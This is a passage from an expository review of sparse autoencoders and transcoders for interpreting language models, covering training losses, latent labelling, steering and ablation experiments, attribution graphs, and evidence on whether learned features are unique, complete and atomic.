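An inexact reconstruction can have a lower loss than the exact one. With λ = 0.5, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 for the error plus 0.5 × 3 for the strengths, or 1.5. Setting b_enc to −0.1 for each latent lowers the two strengths to 1.9 and 0.9 and changes the reconstruction to (2.44, 0.72). The error is 0.032 and the penalty is 1.4, so the loss falls to 1.432. Because training minimizes this loss, the L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are active.

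### TopK and Matryoshka

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed this bias by dropping the penalty. Their TopK version keeps the k strongest latents and sets all others to zero, so the loss measures only the reconstruction error. In the toy SAE, k = 2 reconstructs the vector exactly, while k = 1 keeps only "dogs" and has an error of 1. The limits of 50 and 100 active latents in *Qwen-Scope* are values of k. For the same number of active latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed vectors more accurately than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the advantage grew with the total number of latents.

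L1 and TopK control how many latents are active. The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes which latents the list contains. During training, it has to rebuild each vector several times, first with only a short section at the start of the list, then with longer and longer sections:

loss = error with the first m₁ latents + error with the first m₂ latents + … + error with all latents

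The first latents must therefore be useful without the rest, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves the details to later latents. The method is meant to stop narrow entries from replacing general ones in a long list.

None of these losses measures whether a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long list with k = 1 could include a separate latent for every possible vector. Such a list would be perfectly accurate and perfectly sparse but would explain nothing.

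Some latents also stop responding to any input during training and are then called dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match vectors that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues instead set each latent to start by reading along the same direction that it adds to the output, and also trained dead latents to model the remaining error.

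### How a latent gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of latents, each with a direction but no name. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers can interpret a latent by finding the inputs that activate it most or by intervening along its direction. They usually begin labeling a latent by looking at its most activating inputs.

Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the texts that activate them most. They therefore divided each latent's range of activation into eleven equal intervals and sampled texts from each one.

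They also checked which tokens a latent promotes. Multiplying the latent's direction by the matrices between it and the output gives how much the latent raises or lowers each token's score. In a one-layer model, this is close to the latent's whole effect on the output. In a deeper model, the same calculation ignores the later layers, as the logit lens does.

Nobody can read the examples for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of texts in which a latent was active and asked for an explanation. Claude then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would respond to each token in 60 new snippets. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to decide which tokens the latent promotes. It was right 74% of the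 time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One of the researchers also scored a sample of latents and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. He gave each one up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts and the promoted tokens. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about a typical neuron.

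Automated scores can be too high, though. Gao and colleagues cite a unit from earlier work that responded to "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" got a high score because it covered every case where the unit was active, and the scoring gave little weight to cases where it wasn't. To measure both kinds of error, they described latents with simple token patterns. *Recall* is the share of the latent's activations that the pattern catches, and *precision* is the share of the pattern's matches on which the latent is active. The pattern for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for another had 0.06 and 0.05. The second latent may still have a meaning, since some concepts have no fixed pattern of tokens.

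### One latent in detail

Bricken and colleagues could check the labels of a few latents without relying on anyone's judgment. For example, latent 3450 in their main SAE, which has 4,096 latents, seemed to respond to Arabic script. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, reserves certain blocks for this script, so a program can calculate how likely any token is to belong to it.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The latter share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Other characters mostly activated it weakly, which could mean that the latent's direction is slightly wrong, that it picks up interference from overlapping directions, or that a weak response represents low confidence.

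Latent 3450 also missed some Arabic. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score. In the random examples, it missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, five times, and each time a different latent for Arabic script was active instead. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into two tokens, latent 3450 usually responded only to the second. The label "Arabic script" is therefore too broad for this latent. Several latents together respond to Arabic script, and which parts of it latent 3450 responds to seems to depend partly on how the tokenizer splits the text.

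No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to text in a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of which was in Arabic script.

An SAE might find intelligible latents because text has intelligible patterns, whatever the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. So the richer latents depend on what the model learned, but a latent that responds to only one token would be just as easy to label in a model that had learned nothing.

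### The large studies of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful list. People should be able to describe when each latent is active, its effects on later layers should fit that description, and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or whether the features are just a convenient way to describe it.

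*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) is a similar paper that addresses the same problem of polysemantic neurons. Its preprint, which appeared in September 2023, shortly before theirs, reported that latents were easier to interpret than the units from comparable methods and could be used to locate the cause of a given behaviour more precisely. The preprint also described a more ambitious goal, enumerative safety, in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model will not do certain dangerous things. This goal requires the whole list, whereas a few good entries are enough to locate the cause of one behaviour.

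Both groups had worked with small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. Gao and colleagues trained one on a late layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text.

| | Model | Latents | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 4,096 (main SAE) | 4% |
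| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% |
| | | 4 million | 35% |
| | | 34 million | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% |

The largest list by name was therefore not the largest in use, since only about 12 million of the 34 million latents ever responded.

Some of the latents for Claude 3 Sonnet are good candidates for concepts. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on vectors from text. No single token covers all of these. There were also latents for Albert Einstein, for Rosalind Franklin and for functions that add numbers. The addition latent, which has no equivalent token either, responded to the name of a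 function that adds, even if the function does so only by calling another, but not to the name of a function that multiplies.

Few of the latents corresponded to neurons. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurs in text. A concept was more likely than not to have one once its frequency reached about one divided by the number of living latents. The largest SAE therefore covered concepts that occur about once in 12 million words. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion words would need a list with about a billion living latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London,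 but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

Latents can together represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, which together would identify New York City. Still, the frequency rule suggests that the SAE's size, rather than the model, determines where the list ends.

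The third condition, how much of the layer the latents account for, is the hardest to assess. Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They compared this decline with the decline from setting all the activations to zero. By this measure, their main SAE preserved 79% of the block's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

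Gao and colleagues' SAE scored 98.2% on a scale of this kind, but setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. They preferred to measure how much training a model would need to predict equally well. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, **GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4**, which is a large loss from changing one layer. Their results also fitted a formula better when it included an amount of error that no number of latents removes, perhaps because part of each vector is noise or has some structure other than a sparse sum.

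### Whether the model uses latents

An SAE is trained on the vectors at one site, without information about what later layers do with them. Its latents could therefore describe patterns that are present in the vectors but that the model never uses. For the same reason, experiments on the model are a fair test of the labels that researchers choose from texts, because nothing in the SAE's training would make a latent's effects match its label.

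In their smallest SAE, Templeton and colleagues tested a latent that had responded to a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function for adding two numbers. It was active on the same mistake in C and Scheme code, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it didn't respond to misspellings in general. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

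They then held the latent at fixed values while the model ran, a method called steering. With correct code in the prompt, they set the latent to three times its highest observed value in ordinary text, and the model made up an error message. With the misspelt code, they set it to minus five times that value, and the model gave the result the function would have had without the mistake. When they added the symbol that begins a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

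Steering worked for other latents too. Raising the addition latent while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3 and say that the function returns a sum. Raising the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic presented this effect to the public in *Golden Gate Claude*.

These experiments demonstrate that the directions have the effects their labels predict. They are weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on those directions, because the values used are far outside the normal range. For example, a latent's strength is never negative, so the SAE could not assign a value of "minus five times the maximum" to any text. Setting an active latent to zero, known as ablation, is a better test because it removes only what was already there.

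Templeton and colleagues tested the effect of individual latents on a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They removed each active latent in turn and measured how much the score for "sad" fell relative to "happy". The two with the largest effects represented a person's wish to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and sadness, active on "John feels". So the model had already begun to infer John's emotion at this layer, but it still used what he had said.

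Apart from latents that respond to the start of a text, the most active latents were a different group. The latent for the wish to be alone again came first, but the next two, which responded to the "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone", had little effect on the answer. How strongly a latent responds to a text is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is using it for the task.

Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script passed both kinds of test. Setting it to zero in Arabic text made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens that followed. Holding it at its maximum while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" made the model write Arabic script instead of numbers.

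Ablation still can't establish that a latent is a unit, since "blue square" passed the same test in the imaginary model of colours and shapes.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Removing latents one at a time is slow because the model has to run again for each one, so Templeton and colleagues also used a faster estimate called *attribution*. They calculated how fast the difference between the scores for "sad" and "happy" changes along a latent's direction, and multiplied this rate by the latent's strength. In their case studies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of removing the latents.

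Attribution can also connect latents in one layer to latents in a later one, but the MLP blocks in between get in the way. Their nonlinearity means that a latent's effect changes with whatever else is active. A *transcoder* avoids this by imitating the block. It has the same parts as an SAE, but where an SAE rebuilds the vector it has read, a transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

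- SAE: x → latents → an approximation of x
- Transcoder: x → latents → an approximation of MLP(x)

If transcoders stand in for all the MLP blocks, each latent writes to the residual stream and later latents read from it. With the attention weights and the normalization held at the values they had on a particular prompt, the direct effect of latent i on a later latent j at the same position is

effect = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

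where fᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it adds and eⱼ is the direction along which latent j is read. If fᵢ is 2 and the inner product is 0.5, latent i contributes 1 to latent j. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the largest of these effects, from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token.

As Leask and colleagues mention, Dunefsky and others used transcoders in 2024 to simplify the analysis of how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. Anthropic later applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

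The second step is essential because a transcoder learns to match a block's output but might compute it differently, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there. Each graph also describes a single prompt and includes terms for whatever the transcoders failed to predict. Since it takes the attention weights as given, it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

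### What laboratories use latents for

At Google DeepMind, McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* with the Matryoshka method and released transcoders alongside the SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic now use latents as one tool among several, as in the studies of line length and the J-lens.

Other researchers use latents to change models or sort data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites papers on removing knowledge from a model, strengthening its refusals, filtering training data and building search systems. Most of these uses don't require latents to be the model's own units. A latent that responds reliably to medical text can help filter a dataset even if the model represents medicine in some other way.

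## Are learned features unique, complete and atomic?

Latents must meet stricter requirements to serve as an inventory of concepts than to filter data or steer a model. If they are the model's own units, a second training run should produce the same latents, lengthening the list should eventually reveal no new units, and no latent should be a combination of others.

### Different runs, different lists

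An SAE's directions start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, with only the seed changed. Each SAE in their main pair had 32,768 latents and was trained to reconstruct the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M, a small research model.

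Latent 12 in one list may correspond to latent 30,000 in the other, so the researchers first had to match latents across the lists. They used an algorithm that gives every latent a different partner and makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. They ran it once on the directions used to compute the latents' activations and once on the directions that latents add. They counted two latents as shared if both runs paired them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

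By this standard, the two lists shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, two lists of 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. Most pairs were either very similar or almost unrelated, so a badly placed threshold doesn't seem to explain the low figures.

Some of the remaining latents were meaningful. One latent in the first Pythia list responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the latent. The latent paired with it in the second list had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some concepts that another run finds, although latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average.

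The share of latents with no counterpart in any other run fell slowly as runs were added. With nine SAEs, it was still about 35% in a typical list, and the trend suggested that it would never reach zero. Longer lists and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found an overlap of over 90%, but with shorter lists and the L1 penalty.

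Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent that adds a similar direction, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement for other types of SAE:

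| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained with several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable list of features is also the least accurate. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable features for TopK; their share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

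But the unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents also tend to respond more to surface patterns. Automatic descriptions mention substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

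### Why the lists differ

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents change from run to run but lie mostly in a smaller region of the space, which stays similar. These latents are therefore not simply noise. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of the runs.

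A result from sparse coding explains why uniqueness is hard to guarantee when several directions lie in a plane. The *spark* of a list of directions is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, no vector can be written in two different ways as a weighted sum of at most m directions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so any list containing them has a spark of at most 3. The guarantee then covers only sums with one active direction, whereas SAEs typically use dozens.

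The rotation argument against dimensions applies here too. The plane is a property of the model, but the choice of directions within it may not be. Curved representations can also be divided in more than one way. One run could divide the count of characters in a line into ranges such as 35–55 and 45–65, and another into 40–60 and 50–70, and neither would be wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that this causes every unstable latent.

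*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires independent runs to agree both on the directions and on which of them are active for each vector. The standard ignores the order of the directions and their signs. It ignores signs because most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so their lists often contain a direction and its near opposite as separate entries. According to the paper, which directions are active often varies between runs even when the directions themselves are fairly stable.

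Several methods make the lists of features more consistent across runs. Some tie the directions to examples in the data, train the SAE on text that the model itself wrote, or impose an order on the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it was almost as accurate as an ordinary one. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that six statistics from a single run could largely predict which latents of a TopK SAE would recur, so researchers may not need many runs to find the stable ones.

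Consistency is necessary for a unique inventory but not sufficient. Two SAEs whose directions stayed fixed at the same random values would agree perfectly without having learned any directions. A shared random seed probably helped other researchers match latents across layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

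### What longer lists add

A longer list could contain new concepts or only finer versions of old ones. Leask and colleagues tested for this with a method they call *stitching*. They added a latent from a longer list to a shorter one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had added information that the shorter list lacked, and they called it a *novel* latent. If the error rose, the shorter list already covered the same information, so the SAE was now adding it twice. They called this a *reconstruction* latent and used it to replace similar latents in the shorter list instead.

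Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted latents by similarity. In the SAEs for GPT-2 small, adding a latent from the longer list usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the shorter list was below 0.7. By adding these novel latents and swapping the others, they could turn a list of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

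For example, the list of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the list of 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the shorter list's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the longer list's error rises from 2.23 to 2.52. The same pattern held on average for the 657 latents in the longer list that had no close match in the shorter one.

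Stitching can't show that the longest available list of features is complete, because it finds gaps in a list only by comparing it with a longer one. Templeton and colleagues' largest list for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many London boroughs that the model could name.

A concept without its own entry is not necessarily missing, because several latents can identify it together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of available combinations. By that formula, 16,384 latents taken one or two at a time give about 134 million possible descriptions. But, as with sequences of tokens, somebody has to decide which combinations are entries.

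Artificial data allow a more direct test because researchers know every feature in them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct total number of latents and the correct number of active ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

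The test may be harder than the real task. By the earlier estimate, k active features in d dimensions interfere with each reading by about √(k/d), which is 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions but only 0.26 for 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Interference can't be the whole explanation, however. When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents only on average over many tokens, recovered just three. Both explained a respectable share of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features.

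SAEs also leave part of every real vector unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and others split an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the model's vector can predict and a nonlinear remainder, then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part had a higher error and latents that were harder to interpret. If this part consisted of concepts the original SAE missed only because it had too few latents, the new SAE should have found them more easily. The result fits Gao and colleagues' estimate that some error would remain however many latents an SAE had.

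### Splitting and combining

A latent in a shorter list often *splits* into several narrower ones in a longer list. In Bricken and colleagues' study, for instance, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for letters, for digits and for encoded text. Splitting alone doesn't rule out atomic units, since the narrower latents could be the atoms, and a long enough list would then include them.

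Leask and colleagues found a problem that gets worse with longer lists. Some latents in their longer lists were each similar to several latents in a shorter list, as if they combined those shorter-list latents. The example of three colours and three shapes shows how this can happen. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1. The vector for a blue square is then their sum, which has a length of 1.41.

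| | Six latents (three colours, three shapes) | Nine latents (one per combination) |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Strengths | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Error of a TopK SAE with k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latents needed for ten colours and ten shapes | 20 | 100 |

Using one latent for a coloured shape, instead of one for the colour and one for the shape, reduces the L1 penalty by 29%. With TopK, it frees a place for another latent. This holds even if colour and shape are independent and the model handles them separately. The only drawback is that the list of latents must be longer. A short list has no room for a hundred coloured shapes but a long one does, so making a list longer can replace atomic entries with combinations.

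To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. This *meta-SAE* used 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, to reconstruct the directions of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small, with about four meta-latents per direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

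The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a similar number of latents. Their descriptions were also informative. Given the descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the other four options were random latents, so recognising the general subject was often enough.

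These results are good evidence that latents have parts in common, but weaker evidence that Einstein is not a unit for the model. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The unexplained 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Similar concepts may also have similar directions without one being built from the other. The direction for "Einstein" could lie close to the one for "scientist" because the model processes the two similarly in many contexts. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the parts inside the model and checking whether its use of "Einstein" changes accordingly.

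### Entries with holes

Sparsity can also stop a general latent from activating on some inputs it should cover, without replacing it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Every "Lily" should activate both. But if the "Lily" latent's direction already includes what women's names have in common, the SAE needs only one active latent instead of two, as with the blue square. The general latent then activates on other women's names but not on "Lily".

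Chanin and others described this effect in 2024 and named it *absorption*. In another example, from Paulo and Belrose, a latent for words that start with L fails to respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. The gaps are hard to notice because the texts that activate the general latent most strongly all fit its label. Anyone who used a general latent for women's names to find every such name in a text would miss the ones that the SAE had learned best.

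Adding more latents may not be enough to capture a hierarchy of concepts. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and ask when latents can pick out that set. A latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active for two vectors, it is also active for every vector on the line between them. If wolves lay between dogs and cats, any group of latents that were all active for both dogs and cats would also be active for wolves, so the group could not stand for "pets". Splitting "animals" into narrower latents could produce one for dogs and one for cats, but someone would still have to combine them with an "or" to get "pets".

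### The model or the text

A list of latents that isn't unique, complete or atomic could still describe something real about the model, but a more basic worry is that the list might describe only the text. Bricken and colleagues found that latents from a one-layer model with shuffled weights were much less interesting than those from the trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

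Researchers trained SAEs on trained Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of latents, and they tested whether it could use each description to recognise the tokens that activate the latent. Latents from the random copies scored lower than those from the trained models at smaller sizes, but about as well at the largest size. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the same token received a new random embedding each time it occurred.

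SAE latents from a random network may be easy to describe because the network still gives each token a consistent vector, which lets an SAE learn latents such as "the word 'salt'". Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent. This variety increased from layer to layer in the trained models, while latents in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A good description therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. A latent's response to many different wordings of one idea is better evidence.

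Stability across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still received high scores for their descriptions. Testing for uniqueness is therefore useful even when a set of features doesn't fully pass.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they fixed either the directions that latents add or the directions they read along at random values. In a milder version, the directions that latents add could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. They report these scores:

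| | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The paper concludes that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's features, because SAEs that could hardly have found them score nearly as well. The evidence supports this better than the broader conclusion that training an SAE achieves nothing, which would be a mistake. The milder version can still learn a great deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that value, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even an SAE with fixed output directions learns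 when each latent should be active.

### Latents for reasoning

Latents for abstract concepts are especially easy to mislabel. To find latents for reasoning, researchers often compare text that works through a problem step by step with text that doesn't, and select the latents that respond much more to the step-by-step text. But step-by-step text also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also select a latent for those words.

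Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they selected the 100 latents with the largest difference and listed the tokens that activated each latent most. They then inserted a few of these tokens into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

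For the remaining latents, the researchers asked a language model to construct counterexamples. It wrote text that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, and it reworded passages of reasoning so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the latents. No latent met all of the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation based on sparsity. Suppose that reasoning always comes with a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", plus other activity of total size 1 that is spread over 100 directions and differs between passages. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, the best sparse description lowers every strength by 0.25 and sets anything below 0.25 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, so almost all of them disappear. A bound that Ma and colleagues prove implies that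 at most 1.4% of their combined squared size survives. An SAE can therefore keep the cue and lose most of the reasoning that came with it.

The rewording experiment is evidence against the explanation that a latent that activates on an inserted "wait" represents reasoning and the model has misclassified the text. A latent for reasoning should stay active when only the wording changes. However, the results don't show that the model lacks a representation of reasoning. "Reasoning" covers deduction, checking, backtracking and more, so the model may have no single variable for it, in which case no method would find one latent that tracks them all.

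### Are canonical units necessary?

One response to these findings is to improve the training. According to Grindrod, Matryoshka training, which pushes general concepts to the start of the list, has reduced both absorption and the combining of latents. It doesn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy. Grindrod sampled latents from a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and found forms of the verb "to be" in the most general section, but also errors in one way of compiling computer code, while the word "the" appeared in the most specific section. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the Matryoshka SAE recovered somewhat more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

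Another reply, from Leask and colleagues, is to choose a list length for each task rather than look for a single correct list. A short list may work better for detecting any mention of chemistry, but distinguishing one element from another requires a long one. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose regard latents as a useful way of dividing up the space, and suggest that one can divide the resulting categories further.

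This is a reasonable way to use SAEs, but it means no longer claiming that their latents are an inventory of the model's concepts. It suits an investigator who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer, because they can test the relevant latents one by one. Enumerative safety, however, relies on a complete list to rule out dangerous behaviour, so it fails if concepts appear in one run and not in the next.

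The stable latents support a position between the two. They recur in nearly every run, account for most of what SAEs reconstruct, and mostly disappear when the model's weights are random. We would expect this if an SAE found some of the model's units and chose the rest of its latents more arbitrarily. But recurring latents can be combinations of units, because the training objective rewards combining in every run. For example, if blue squares are common enough, all 96 SAEs might have a latent for them.

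### Atoms of meaning or a network

Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether meanings have parts. On a *decompositional* view, the meaning of a word consists of more basic meanings, as "bachelor" might consist of "unmarried" and "man". *Atomism* holds that each unit has its meaning independently of all the others. *Holism* holds that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words.

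Grindrod and colleagues had argued that language models fit holism, because the models represent each word by how close it is to other words. On this account, two models capture the same meaning for "queen" if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. SAEs seem to challenge this. If a model's vector for "king" is a sum of latents such as "royal", "male" and "leader", the word's meaning might come from those parts instead of its neighbours.

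Grindrod argues that latents adding up to the vector does not show that they are parts of the meaning. If one printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical. One could rebuild every word from a shared stock of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Whether latents are better candidates for parts of meaning than the strips depends on what they respond to.

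To see whether latents are the basic parts of word meanings, Grindrod looked at Bricken and colleagues' latents for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The four that were clearly active responded to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The "grow" latent carried nearly all of the word's meaning, while the others mostly described its grammar and context. Random latents from Gemma-2-2B were no more basic, and included ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations. Grindrod concludes that latents are further items on the same level as words, rather than parts of their meanings, and that they can be placed alongside words in one large network of similarities.

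The examples support the negative conclusion, although one word in a one-layer model is weak evidence. Grindrod also uses an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which is less convincing. Fodor argued that if "red" consisted of "coloured" and something else, that other part should be a possible meaning by itself, yet nothing seems to be left that isn't already a colour. This is less of a puzzle for vectors, because subtracting what all colours have in common from the vector for "red" leaves a direction that distinguishes red from other colours. The model can use that direction even if no text ever produces it alone.

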